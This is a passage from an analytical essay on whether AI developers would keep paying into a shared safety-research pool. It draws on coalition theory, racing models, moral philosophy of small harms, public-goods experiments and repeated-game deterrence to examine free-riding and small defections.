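| Companies in the coalition | Each one inside nets | Each one outside gets |
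|---|---|---|
| 6 | $170 million | – |
| 5 | $125 million | $225 million |
| 4 | $80 million | $180 million |
| 3 | $35 million | $135 million |
| 2 | nothing, since they stop paying | nothing |

When all six developers belong, each nets $170 million, but any one of them could leave and get $225 million while the other five carried on. Leaving a group of five would raise a member's net from $125 million to $180 million, and leaving a group of four would raise it from $80 million to $135 million. Departures stop at three members, because if one of those left, the remaining two would get back only 90 cents on each dollar and stop paying, and the one that left would lose its $35 million. No outsider wants to join the three either, since its net would fall from $135 million to $80 million.

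The stable size is therefore the smallest whole number that is at least 1/*m*, as Burger and Kolstad proved for the general case. With sixty members, *m* is 0.045 and 1/*m* is about 22.2, so 23 stay in. Each receives 23 times $4.5 million, or $103.5 million, and pays $100 million, for a net gain of $3.5 million. Each of the 37 outsiders also receives $103.5 million but pays nothing. If all sixty had paid, each would have netted $170 million.

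The 23 companies still raise $2.3 billion of a possible $6 billion, so the public might get a good deal of research. But the agreement barely benefits the companies that pay. If one left and the other 22 kept paying, each of the 22 would be $1 million a year worse off than if the coalition had never formed. McEvoy and Stranlund describe coalitions of this kind as extremely fragile for that reason.

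They also show that if the companies decide one after another instead of all at once, the first ones refuse, knowing that the later ones will have to join or there will be no pool. In the six-member example, the first three would stay out and the last three would pay. A developer that can credibly announce early that it won't take part therefore has an advantage.

More valuable research makes the problem worse. If each dollar in the sixty-member pool produced $9 instead of $2.70, *m* would be 15 cents and only seven companies would stay in. Each would net $5 million, compared with $800 million if everyone paid. Because each member would get more from each dollar, a smaller group would be enough to keep the pool going, and more companies could leave without ending it.

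In laboratory experiments, Burger and Kolstad found that coalitions grew larger when the benefits were higher, which contradicts a core prediction of the theory. People also contributed more when they could form coalitions than when they could not. These results are a good reason not to expect exactly 23 of 60 developers to stay in a real pool.

The number of members in a stable coalition also depends on the form of the payoffs. In *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade*, Eichner and Pethig report that no more than three countries sign in the basic treaty model if emissions have to stay positive, but considerably more may sign once the model includes trade. Differences between members can enlarge a coalition without achieving much. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* cites work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large stable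 coalitions appear only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. A safety pool could likewise grow large by signing up dozens of companies that had to contribute almost nothing.

In these models, a company can defect only by leaving openly. A member does whatever the coalition decides, so it cannot stay in and quietly send 95% of what it owes. The three companies in the smaller pool stay only because, if one left, the others would see it and stop paying. They would not stop paying over a shortfall they didn't notice.

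### The gain from getting ahead

So far a defector has gained only the money it saved. If it owes computing power, it can use the withheld chips to improve its own models, which may be worth more to it than the chips cost. Write *g* for that extra value per dollar of computing power. The gain from defecting becomes

$$c(1-m+g).$$

For cash, *g* is usually close to zero, because an extra $100 million rarely lets a large company do anything it could not already do. It would also be close to zero for computing power if companies could buy as many chips as they wanted at the market price, because they would keep buying until another dollar's worth earned them only a dollar. But *g* can be large when chips are scarce, and Anthropic's reliance on expensive short-term contracts suggests that chips have been scarce.

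*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) describes a model in which companies divide computing power between safety and performance. A company's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total performance of all the companies, so any extra value it gains comes from its rivals.

Suppose six equal companies each devote $10 billion worth of computing power to performance, and the winner gets a prize worth $200 billion (both figures are invented). Suppose also that performance grows with the square root of computing power, as in Jensen and colleagues' illustrations. If one company withholds $100 million worth from the pool and uses it on its own models, it has 1% more computing power and about 0.5% better performance. Its chance of winning rises from 16.67% to 16.74%. The higher chance is worth about $138 million, which is $38 million more than the computing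 power cost, so *g* is 0.38. This raises the company's gain from defecting from $55 million to $93 million.

The other five lose that $138 million between them, about $28 million each, in addition to the $45 million worth of research each has lost. If all six defect, they all improve equally, so each is back to a one-in-six chance and has given up the research without gaining an advantage.

Olson observed that firms in a market want fewer rivals, since one firm's sale is another's loss, while groups that want something everyone can enjoy usually welcome new members, who help to pay for it. AI developers belong to both kinds of group, which helps explain why they are awkward partners. They lose little if a free-rider reads the safety research they use, but they lose ground to any competitor that keeps its chips while they give theirs away.

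Losing ground to the 37 outsiders could easily break up the 23-member coalition. Each member nets only $3.5 million, so if contributing cost each of them $4 million in lost ground, all 23 would do better to stop.

Many people inside the companies believe the competitive pressure is strong. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition calling for an international framework to slow development. The signatories said that no laboratory could risk slowing down alone. They had a reason to stress this because they were asking for government action, but their view is at least consistent with a sizeable *g*.

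### How strong the competitive part might be

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, the economist Li Gan has tried to separate the motive that comes from bearing only part of the harm from the motive to get ahead. Gan models how fast companies develop AI rather than what they pay into a fund. Three equal laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Moving faster brings profits sooner and improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it leaves less time to learn how to make the models safe. A catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys the business of all three.

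Gan compares the laboratories' choices using a hurdle, which is how much an extra month of delay must reduce the total hazard before a laboratory will accept the delay. Hurdles are in percent per month. When the overall risk is low, a hurdle of 1% means that the extra month must lower the chance of catastrophe by roughly one percentage point.

| Who sets the speed | Hurdle for one month's delay |
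|---|---|
| A common rule for all three | 0.25% |
| Each laboratory, with no prize for speed | 0.75% |
| Each laboratory, racing for the prize | 8.3% |

Under a common rule, the only cost of a month's delay is that profits arrive later, which Gan values at 0.25%. A laboratory that slows down alone bears the same cost but removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. It therefore needs three times as much safety in return, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the gain it requires. Waiting also gives its rivals a better chance of winning the prize, which adds another 7.5 points. The total is 8.25%, so a racing laboratory requires 33 times as much safety for a month's delay as it would under a common rule.

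The shared hazard corresponds to 1 − *m* in the defection formula, since in both cases a company ignores the harm that falls on others. The contest corresponds to *g*. On these figures, getting ahead matters far more than being able to pass the harm on to others.

But Gan inferred the strength of the contest instead of measuring it. The calibration assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. At that speed, an extra month of waiting would reduce the hazard by 8.3%, and Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level was needed to explain why the laboratories still wouldn't wait. The 7.5 points are what was left after accounting for the other two motives.

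These results also depend on how dangerous the technology is. The main case assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan lowered it to 25%, the racing hurdle fell to 1.7%, of which the contest accounts for about one percentage point. The contest still adds more than the shared hazard does, but no longer fifteen times as much.

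In Gan's model, more competitors make each laboratory less willing to wait. With the same assumptions about the prize, the hurdle is 5.0% for two laboratories, 8.3% for three and 10.6% for four. The effect differs from that in the sixty-member pool, where each company cares less because its share of the benefit is smaller. In Gan's model, each additional laboratory is also another rival to take the prize from.

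One laboratory can't achieve much by slowing down alone. If it slows to the speed a common rule would set, the other two only reduce their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

The most relevant result for a safety pool is that laboratories speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels part of the benefit. In one of Gan's cases, each month of safety research yields 25% more knowledge. If the laboratories kept to the same speed, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%, so about a quarter of the improvement is lost. Across the cases in which Gan made safety research more productive, the loss was 26–34%.

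Committing more computing power to safety has a similar side effect. When Gan raised every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25%, the laboratories also raised their capability research share to 75%, taking the computing power from their customers. The risk still fell, to 54%, but it would have been 4% with the same safety share and a common rule on speed.

These numbers come from a calibrated scenario and are not estimates of how any actual AI company would behave. The model also ignores revenue from customers and has each laboratory choose a single fixed speed, so laboratories cannot respond to one another over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a game in which two firms can change speed at any moment. According to Gan's summary, permanent racing is possible in that game when the risk is low but not when it is high. If that is right, Gan's combination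 of a 75% risk and an all-out race may be too pessimistic.

There are likewise two separate reasons to defect from a pool, and a remedy for one may leave the other in place. Suppose each dollar in the six-member pool produced $6 of benefits, so that *m* rose to 1. A member that owed cash would then gain nothing by defecting, but one that owed computing power, with the *g* of 0.38 from the earlier example, would still gain $38 million.

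The faster racing would also make the pool less valuable. If all of the $2.70 in benefits from each dollar came from lower risk, and members canceled 30% of that by speeding up, each dollar would yield $1.89. In the six-member pool, each member's return per dollar would drop from 45 cents to about 32, and a member that withheld $100 million in cash would gain about $68 million instead of $55 million.

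## Does it deter people that the harm is small and spread over many?

The calculations so far count only what a defector gains and loses. But some people who run AI companies may be unwilling to break a promise because of what it would cost everyone else. Their reluctance could depend on how thinly that cost is spread. In the sixty-member pool, a member that withholds 5% of its dues costs each of the others $225,000, which a large company would hardly notice. Philosophers have argued since the 1980s about whether such small losses matter morally, and economists have tested whether people act as though they do.

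### Whether tiny harms count

Derek Parfit's *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), makes the classic case that an act can be wrong because of its effects on others even if nobody can perceive those effects.

Parfit's best-known example, retold for general readers in the New Statesman, has a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. If each torturer turned one victim's dial from 1 to 1,000, each would obviously be doing something terrible. Suppose instead that each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial up by one notch. The victims end the day in the same agony, but no torturer has made anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thought it absurd that this change could make the torturers innocent.

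Another of his examples closely resembles a shared fund. Many wounded, desperately thirsty people are lying in a desert, and an equal number of helpers each have a pint of water. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart, which will divide the water among all the wounded. One pint adds only a drop or so to what each person drinks, so a helper who keeps it leaves nobody noticeably thirstier, but if every helper does so, the wounded get no water.

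According to *What Is the Point of Helping?*, some philosophers accept that a helper who keeps one pint has harmed no one, and regard such cases as unfortunate situations in which no individual has done wrong. This position is uncomfortable when applied to real accidents. In *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, Shrader-Frechette (1987) pointed out that the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, besides killing people, allegedly did slight and imperceptible harm to many others, and asked whether we should ignore acts that do only that kind of harm.

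Parfit first answered that each person should consider what they all do together. He withdrew this answer in a rough draft from 1988, *What We Together Do*, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of each person's own act are enough to explain what is wrong with that act.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, defended a version of that view using expected value, which is the size of each possible effect multiplied by its probability. Suppose a shop orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't change what it orders, but one in 25 triggers another crate. A customer who doesn't know which purchase will do so has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 deaths, and

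$$\frac{1}{25}\times 25 = 1,$$

so the expected effect of buying a chicken is one dead chicken, exactly as if the shop ordered them singly.

Kagan argued that cases like the torturers' work the same way. If a victim says "no worse than this morning" at the first notch and "much worse" at the last, the answer must change somewhere in between, and any torturer might be the one who changes it.

Julia Nefsky replied that there may be no such point. "Worse than this morning" could be vague, like "bald", so that no single notch takes the victim from one state to the other. *What Is the Point of Helping?* goes further and says that her objections make Kagan's approach untenable. Richard Chappell disagrees in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013). He argues that either many contributions each make a very small difference or a few make a large one, and that the expected harm is much the same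 in both cases.

### What one shortfall costs

When one of sixty members withholds $5 million, the other 59 lose about $13.3 million between them, or about $225,000 each. Small financial harms are easier to establish than small pains, since nobody disputes that $225,000 is a loss. The members of a pool are therefore more like the victims in McMahan (2021), *Defence Against Parfit’s Torturers*, who each suffer a small but perceptible harm. Spreading the same total loss over more companies would make it harder to notice but would not reduce it.

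A pool might also spend its money in large blocks, for example by funding only projects that cost $50 million each. Suppose the member doesn't know how close the total is to the next multiple of $50 million. The member's missing $5 million will usually make no difference, because the pool would have had that much left over anyway. But one time in ten, the pool will fund one fewer project. A tenth of $50 million is $5 million, so the expected loss of research is the same as if the pool could spend every dollar separately.

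One member's $5 million will also almost certainly not decide whether a serious AI accident harms the public, but even a minute chance of preventing a very costly accident may be worth more than $5 million. Nefsky has doubts about this kind of reasoning too. According to Chappell's *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she notes that the appeal to expected value always relies on either an extremely small chance or a very tiny difference.

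Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences response*, raises a more practical objection to the expected-value answer, which is that slack can absorb the effect of one person's choice. In a supply chain, for example, shops and wholesalers hold spare stock and throw some of it away, so someone who knows how the business works may be confident that one purchase will change nothing. The chance of triggering an order could then be far below 1 in 25.

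How well the objection fits a pool depends on what its members contribute. If a fund keeps a cash reserve, a shortfall this year may cancel no projects, but it only postpones the loss by leaving less money for later years. Unused computing time, however, can't be saved for later. If researchers regularly leave a tenth of the pledged hours unused, one member of sixty can hold back 5% of its share without affecting the research. This is probably the best excuse a defector could have, but it holds only while few others use it. If all sixty held back 15%, the shortfall would exceed the unused hours and cut into the research.

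Showing that a shortfall does harm doesn't give a company a reason to care about it. One can work out how much it would have to care. With the notation of the previous section, a member that owes *c* gains *c*(1 − *m*) by defecting and costs the other *n* − 1 members (*n* − 1)*mc*. If it values a dollar lost by another member at *w* dollars of its own, it will pay when

$$w \ge \frac{1-m}{(n-1)\,m}.$$

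That comes to 24 cents in the six-member pool and 36 cents in the sixty-member pool. So a company that counted everybody's losses would need to care only moderately more about the others in the large pool, even though each of them loses a tenth as much.

### People who don't count the victims

Many people do not take everyone's losses into account. In *One, Two, Many* (2017), Schumacher, Kesternich and colleagues studied choices that benefit one or two people at the expense of a group. One player, the decider, chose how much of a good to provide. Each unit could pay money to the decider, to a poorer player called the receiver, or to both, and it took a fixed amount from each payer. The researchers set the number of payers at 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32, so the total harm from each unit rose with the number of payers.

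Deciders took less when there were four payers than when there was one, but beyond four, the number made no difference on average. In one game with 32 payers, each unit gave the decider and the receiver one point each and took one point from every payer. *Insensitivity to group size when benefits for a few are traded off* (2016), the researchers' own summary, reports that the average choice was 5.6 units, which gave the two beneficiaries 11.2 points in total and took 179.2 from the payers. The researchers estimated that about 65% of people ignored the size of the group in at least some of the games, although these people gave some weight to the payers' welfare.

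About a quarter of those who gave most to the receiver in a simple sharing game still took the maximum from the payers when the costs were large and spread over many people. The researchers suggest that people imagine themselves in the place of one typical victim, because it is hard to imagine being a whole group.

An earlier version of the work, *Us and Them* (2014), reports a similar pattern among 383 students in Munich with 1, 3, 6 and 40 payers. In two of its games, the total cost stayed the same, so each payer lost less as the number of payers grew. These games are closer to a pool with a fixed sum of benefits to divide. The researchers say the results fit their main interpretation, since someone who pictures a single typical payer would see less harm as the group grew.

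The table applies this to the two pools, showing how much a member would have to value a dollar lost by another company to prefer paying to defecting. The first row assumes that the member counts every company. The second assumes that it treats any number above four as four, as the average decider did, and the last assumes that it thinks of only one typical company.

| How the member counts the others | 6 members | 60 members |
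|---|---|---|
| All of them | $0.24 | $0.36 |
| Four at most | $0.31 | $5.31 |
| One typical company | $1.22 | $21.22 |

In the small pool, a moderately considerate member that counts up to four would still pay. In the large one, it would pay only if it cared about its competitors five times as much as about itself. Nobody has run the experiment with AI companies, but these illustrations show how spreading the harm over more members could weaken a restraint that works reasonably well among six.

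The kind of victim may matter as well as the number. In 1956 the sociologist Erwin Smigel published a survey in which people disapproved less of stealing from large businesses and government than from small businesses. *How victim type and social value orientation affect dishonest behavior* describes a later experiment in which 368 people could misreport private information for money, at the expense of either another participant or the experimenter's budget. Participants who generally cared about other people's payoffs cheated less when the money came from another participant than when it came from the budget. Those who cared mainly about their own payoffs cheated much more overall.

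Kobis and colleagues (2019) combined many studies of lying in which researchers had encouraged some participants to rely on intuition, for example by hurrying them. Relying on intuition raised the odds of lying by about 46% when the lie harmed an abstract victim, but had no significant effect when it harmed a specific person. This comparison is tentative because the studies varied a great deal and were unevenly split between the two kinds of victim. The findings also suggest that companies might behave somewhat better than hurried participants, since companies seldom decide on a multimillion-dollar payment on impulse.

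Members could see a pool as either an impersonal victim or a group of identifiable people. A finance department may see it as a line in a budget, much like the experimenter's money. But once the pool has promised a grant to a particular laboratory, a missing payment harms people whose names the member can look up.

### "It would have happened anyway"

People may also excuse themselves by reasoning that their own choice changed nothing. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested that excuse by offering people €10 to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would have killed all of them if not for the study, though participants learned this only afterwards.

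Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let one mouse die. Others decided in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight mice died if even one member took the money. Falk and Szech (2017), in an earlier version of the paper, report that 46.0% of those deciding alone took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, and that every group lost all its mice.

Participants were more likely to take the money if they thought someone else in their group would take it anyway. For each ten-point increase in a participant's estimate of the chance that the other seven would all refuse, the likelihood of taking the money was about eight points lower. Of the 17 people who thought nobody else in their group had taken it, only one did. But about 18% of those who thought their choice had no chance of changing the outcome still turned the money down, perhaps because they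 considered taking it wrong regardless of the result.

Most people overestimated their influence. Since 41.4% refused, the chance that seven randomly chosen people would all refuse was about 0.2%, but half the participants put it at 10% or more. People who learn the true odds may become less scrupulous, and Falk and Szech found signs of this in another experiment. Participants could keep €10 or have €15 donated to a charity for children with cancer. In groups of eight, a single selfish choice cancelled the whole donation.

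| Who decided | Kept the €10 in the first round | Change in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 39.7% | less than 1 point |
| Eight people at once | 58.3% | up 12.5 points |
| Eight people in turn | 72.1% | up 14.2 points |

When people chose in turn, hardly anyone gave up the €10 after learning that someone before them had kept it. The donation was already lost by then, so giving up the money could achieve nothing.

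If a testing centre needs every member's payment, a member that hears another has defaulted can truthfully say that its own money would make no difference. A defector from a grant fund cannot truthfully say this, though it may still believe it if the fund is large and its own share is small.

### Why large groups kept contributing

Large groups raise more for a public good than these results might suggest. Olson expected them to raise almost nothing. *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) compared groups of 4 and 10. People contributed less in the larger groups when the per-member return was also lower, but group size made no clear difference when the return stayed the same.

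*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100, in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. In each of ten rounds, a student divided 50 tokens between a private account and a group account. Most students played over several weeks for extra course credit, and anyone who missed a round counted as contributing nothing. When each token in the group account returned 30% of its value to every member, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share than groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 75%, groups of all four sizes contributed about the same share.

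Those returns are very generous for a large group. At 30%, a dollar contributed in a group of 100 produces $30 of benefits. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 3% in groups of 40, where a dollar produced only $1.20, contributions fell substantially over the ten rounds.

Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues studied low returns more thoroughly in *Public good provision by large groups* (2019) by linking laboratories at four German universities. Participants received €1.20 in each of ten rounds and decided how much of it to contribute. The table shows the average share they contributed in some of the groups.

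| People in group | Per-member return | First round | Tenth round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 60 | 0.02 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 60 | 0.06 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

The sixty-member pool, with a return of 0.045, falls between the third and fourth rows. People in the groups in those rows contributed between a fifth and a quarter of what they had. That was not much less than people contributed in the groups of eight, where each member got back several times as much from each euro. Moving from 60 to 100 people at the same return raised contributions slightly. Halving the return from 0.04 to 0.02 cut contributions by more than 40% in groups of either size.

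So Olson was too pessimistic about large groups, at least in the laboratory. But the small groups did badly too, and a pool that collected a fifth of its dues would be a failure. Contributions also fell steadily, partly because some people contribute only as long as enough others do, and they cut back when they saw the average drop. These participants had made no promises, though, and a company that has signed an agreement has at least one more reason to pay.

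To explain why contributions held up as well as they did, Isaac and colleagues looked at how much everyone stood to gain from full cooperation. At a return of 30%, each person in a group of 4 would earn only 10 cents more per round if everybody contributed everything than if nobody contributed. In a group of 100, each would earn $14.50 more. Anyone who understood this had good reason to hope that others would contribute, although keeping their own tokens still paid better.

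They also calculated how much the others would have to contribute, on average, for a contributor to be no worse off than if nobody had contributed. The formula is the same as for *w* above. At a return of 30%, the others had to average 0.78 tokens each for every token the person put in if the group had 4 members, but only 0.02 if it had 100. In the groups of 40 with a return of 3%, where contributions declined, the figure was 0.83. It is 0.24 for the six-member pool and 0.36 for the sixty-member pool, so the larger pool has only a modest disadvantage by this measure.

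Weimann and colleagues preferred another measure, the gap between the per-member return and 1/*n*, the lowest return at which contributing benefits the group. They argue that people cooperate more when the gap is wide because they can more easily see that everyone gains. The gap is 0.283 in the six-member pool and only 0.028 in the sixty-member pool. But the effect levels off. In their experiments, groups with a gap of about 0.03 contributed roughly 20%, and those with a gap of 0.125 contributed 27%. They developed the idea after seeing their first results, then tested it on eight new combinations of group size and return, where it generally predicted contributions better than the alternatives.

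The effect of a pool's size therefore depends heavily on whether each member's benefit shrinks as the pool grows. If sixty members share a fixed sum of benefits, the experiments suggest each will contribute somewhat less than members of a pool of six would. If the research is fully non-rival, so that each of the sixty still gets back 45 cents for every dollar contributed, they might each contribute as much as members of the smaller pool, or more.

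Having many members could do more damage when they try to agree on rules. In an experiment where groups could set up their own institutions, Kosfeld and co-authors found that larger groups were less willing to form institutions that left members unequal. A pool that required contributions from large developers but not small ones would be such an institution.

### From students to companies

Almost everyone in these experiments was a student deciding what to do with a few euros or some course credit. The person who decides whether an AI company delivers its chips is in a different position, most obviously because they don't personally keep the savings.

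*One, Two, Many* suggests that people can be tempted to impose small harms on many others even when they gain nothing themselves. In some of its games only the receiver gained, and about 40% of deciders still ignored how many people bore the cost. Schumacher and colleagues compare these deciders to a doctor who orders an expensive, inessential treatment because the patient is in the room and the other policyholders are not. A manager who keeps chips for a team that badly needs them, at the expense of a pool of distant researchers, may feel loyal rather than selfish.

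Shareholders add to the pressure to default. Under the expected-value argument, a company should count losses that fall on other companies and the public, but its investors don't employ it to do that. An investor who owned equal stakes in all the members would lose from a default, since it costs the members as a group more than it saves. But founders and employees often have most of their wealth in one company. Directors generally have enough discretion to honour a promise that costs a fraction of a percent of revenue, so they could not easily blame shareholders for a small default, though they could more plausibly blame them for a large one.

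Staff who care about safety press companies in the opposite direction, as the July petition for a slowdown showed. But their influence has limits, and the story of the Superalignment team's missing chips came out only after OpenAI had disbanded the team. Employees can embarrass a company over a broken promise if they know about it, but a 5% shortfall in a pool's chip-hours might be known only to a few people in finance and infrastructure, who may not think of it as a safety matter.

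A company also decides as a group, and groups tend to be more calculating than individuals. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012), Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed the experimental evidence and concluded that teams usually come closer than individuals to the choices of a calculating, selfish player. In the linear public goods game, such a player contributes nothing. Tim Wildschut and colleagues, in a 2003 review of psychological experiments, likewise found that groups competed more than individuals in games like the prisoner's dilemma. But laboratory teams lack a company's lawyers and reputation, and a calculating player may well contribute if it expects to meet its partners again next year.

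Dividing the decision within the company could weaken deterrence further. If one department forecasts the spare chips, another schedules them and an executive approves the total, each can believe that the shortfall would have happened without them. Falk and Szech advise organisations that want responsible outcomes to hold individuals accountable and to avoid rules that let the least scrupulous member of a group decide alone. A developer could follow that advice by making one executive accountable for its contribution.

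Companies also have an advantage over the participants in the German experiments because they know who their partners are. The participants saw only the group's average contribution, so they could neither identify a free-rider nor withhold anything from that person alone. If a pool published what each developer had delivered, its members could identify any free-rider.

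## Can members deter small defections by withdrawing their own support?

Knowing who has defaulted is useful only if the other members can respond. They can stop paying too, which requires no court or rule book. If the pool charges annual dues, they can make that choice every year, so a company that defaults this year has to consider whether the pool will exist next year.

### The value of next year's pool

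Suppose the members agree that any default will end the pool for good, an arrangement that game theorists call a grim trigger. In the six-member pool, a company that keeps paying nets $170 million every year. One that defaults gains an extra $55 million, so it nets $225 million this year and nothing afterwards. Write δ for what a dollar next year is worth to the company today. Paying is the better choice if the pool's later years are worth more than the gain from defaulting now:

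$$170\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 55, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{55}{225} \approx 0.24.$$

With sixty members, the gain is $95.5 million and the threshold is 95.5/265.5, or 0.36. A company therefore has to value next year's dollar at at least 24 cents in the small pool and 36 cents in the large one. A company that expects a 10% return on its investments values it at about 91 cents.

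The earlier calculation of how much a member would have to care about the others gave the same two figures because it uses the same formula. A company that doesn't care about other developers can be as reliable as one that does if it wants the pool to exist next year.

Group size alone therefore does not prevent deterrence. As more members join, the threshold rises towards 37 cents (1 divided by 2.70) but never passes it. If the research were fully non-rival, so that each of sixty members still got back 45 cents on the dollar, the threshold would be only 2 cents. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision in a repeated game setting*, likewise found that when the level of provision stays fixed, the patience that cooperation requires falls towards zero as the group grows. But when Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, added a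 small fixed cost of taking part to a model of firms lobbying for a tariff, cooperation broke down in large groups. It survived the same cost when members valued the public good directly.

A fixed end date does more damage than having many members. NVIDIA's pledge, for example, runs for five years. In the fifth year of a pool with that term, members would have no future support to threaten to withdraw. Members who expected defaults that year would have no reason to pay in the fourth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year. An uncertain end date does less damage. If there were a 30% chance each year that the pool would become pointless, perhaps because a government took over its work, a company that normally values next year's dollar at 90 cents would value one from the pool at 63 cents, still well above 36.

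Dues in computing power raise the threshold somewhat. The extra $38 million that a defector gained by using its chips to get ahead increases the six-member threshold from 24 cents to 35 cents.

### Missed defaults and false alarms

The calculations so far assume that the other members notice every default. Suppose instead that they notice a complete default with probability *q*. If a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today, the pool's later years are worth 170 × 0.9/0.1, or $1,530 million, to each member, so a default costs the defaulter an average of $1,530*q* million. That outweighs the $55 million gain from defaulting in the small pool if *q* is at least about 3.6%, and the $95.5 million gain in the large pool if *q* is at least about 6.2%. A member that withholds 5% of its contribution gains only a twentieth as much. If the pool also ended over shortfalls of that size, a detection probability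 of about 0.18% in the small pool or 0.31% in the large one would be enough to deter them.

On these figures, small defections are the easiest to deter. But if members end a pool over a 5% shortfall, they will sometimes end it when no one has defected. The shortfall may arise because a data centre fails, an invoice arrives after the accounts close, or two companies disagree about what an hour on an old chip is worth.

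Counting the current year, a pool that never ends by mistake is worth 170/(1 − 0.9), or $1,700 million, to each member. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a false alarm. Write *V* for the pool's value to a member at the start of a year. The member nets $170 million now, and with 90% probability the pool survives into the next year, so

$$V = 170 + 0.9 \times 0.9\,V, \qquad V = \frac{170}{0.19} \approx 895.$$

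False alarms have destroyed nearly half the pool's value even though every member has paid in full. They also weaken the threat of withdrawal, because companies have less to lose.

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, analysed the same problem in cartels. Each firm in their model sees the market price but not how much the others are selling, so a low price may mean that somebody has cheated or that customers are buying less. The firms respond to a low enough price with a price war, then go back to colluding after a while. In equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out whenever demand is weak. The firms can't ignore low prices, because cheating would then be profitable.

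A pool could also make its response to an alarm temporary by suspending itself for a year instead of closing. The table still uses a 10% risk of a false alarm. Its last two columns show how far above 10% a complete default would have to raise the chance of an alarm to make defaulting unprofitable.

| Response to an alarm | Pool's value to each member | Cost of an alarm to each | Rise needed, 6 members | Rise needed, 60 members |
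|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close for good | $895 million | $805 million | 7 points | 12 points |
| Suspend for a year | $1,560 million | $140 million | 39 points | 68 points |

Suspension preserves most of the pool's value, but members would need much better information about one another. To deter a 5% shortfall, the chance of an alarm would need to rise by less, about 2 percentage points with six members and 3.4 with sixty. A shortfall that small might not raise the chance at all, depending on what the members can see.

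### When one company is too small to see

A 5% shortfall by one of sixty members takes $5 million out of a $6 billion pool, or 0.08%. If members see only the total, and the total moves by 1% from year to year for innocent reasons, they won't be able to detect it.

In *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets* (first published in 1980), Green (1982) proved a similar result for markets. Firms in a large market can't police a cartel themselves unless they have extraordinarily precise information, because each firm is too hard to observe.

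Publishing each company's record may not be enough to deter small defections. In *When Are Nonanonymous Players Negligible?*, Fudenberg, Levine and Pesendorfer (1998) studied one large player facing many small ones, where everybody observes each small player separately but with some error. If the large player has a limited number of possible actions, then as the number of small players grows, the outcomes approach those of a game in which no single small player has any influence. In a pool, the large player might be a manager who receives records from sixty companies but can only make or cancel this year's grants, so one company's record will seldom change the decision.

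Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, worked out how much information a group needs to sustain cooperation. A single yes-or-no signal each year, showing whether everyone cooperated, can sustain cooperation in a group of any size if the signal is never wrong, because any one defector changes it. If members sometimes fail to cooperate by accident, this signal isn't enough for a large group, since someone will almost always have failed. The amount of information the members need then grows in proportion to their number.

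To measure it they use channel capacity, written *C*, which is the most that the available signals can reveal about what the members actually delivered. Cooperation is impossible when the ratio

$$\frac{(1-\delta)\,N}{C}$$

is very large, where *N* is the number of members. In that case nearly everybody does whatever pays best this year. Going from six members to sixty multiplies the ratio by ten. To bring it back down, the pool would need ten times as much information, or members who valued next year's dollar at 99 cents instead of 90. Separate records for each member supply the extra information automatically, as seller ratings do on eBay. A single total does not, because it is one number however many companies contribute to it.

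The result that bears most directly on the grim trigger is Sugaya and Wolitzky's proof that punishing everyone together fails in large groups unless the members are extraordinarily patient. The required patience grows almost exponentially with group size, and better records don't help.

An example with invented error rates shows why. Suppose each member that pays in full has a 2% chance each year of appearing to have defaulted, and any apparent default closes the pool for good. With six members, the chance of closing by mistake is 11% a year (1 − 0.98⁶), and the pool is worth about $838 million to each member. With sixty members, the chance rises to 70%, and the pool is worth only $232 million to each. A member of the larger pool that pays nothing gains $95.5 million. It is certain to be caught, so it gives up a 30% chance of a pool worth 0.9 × $232 million, an expected loss of about $62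 million. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the threat of closing the pool doesn't deter it.

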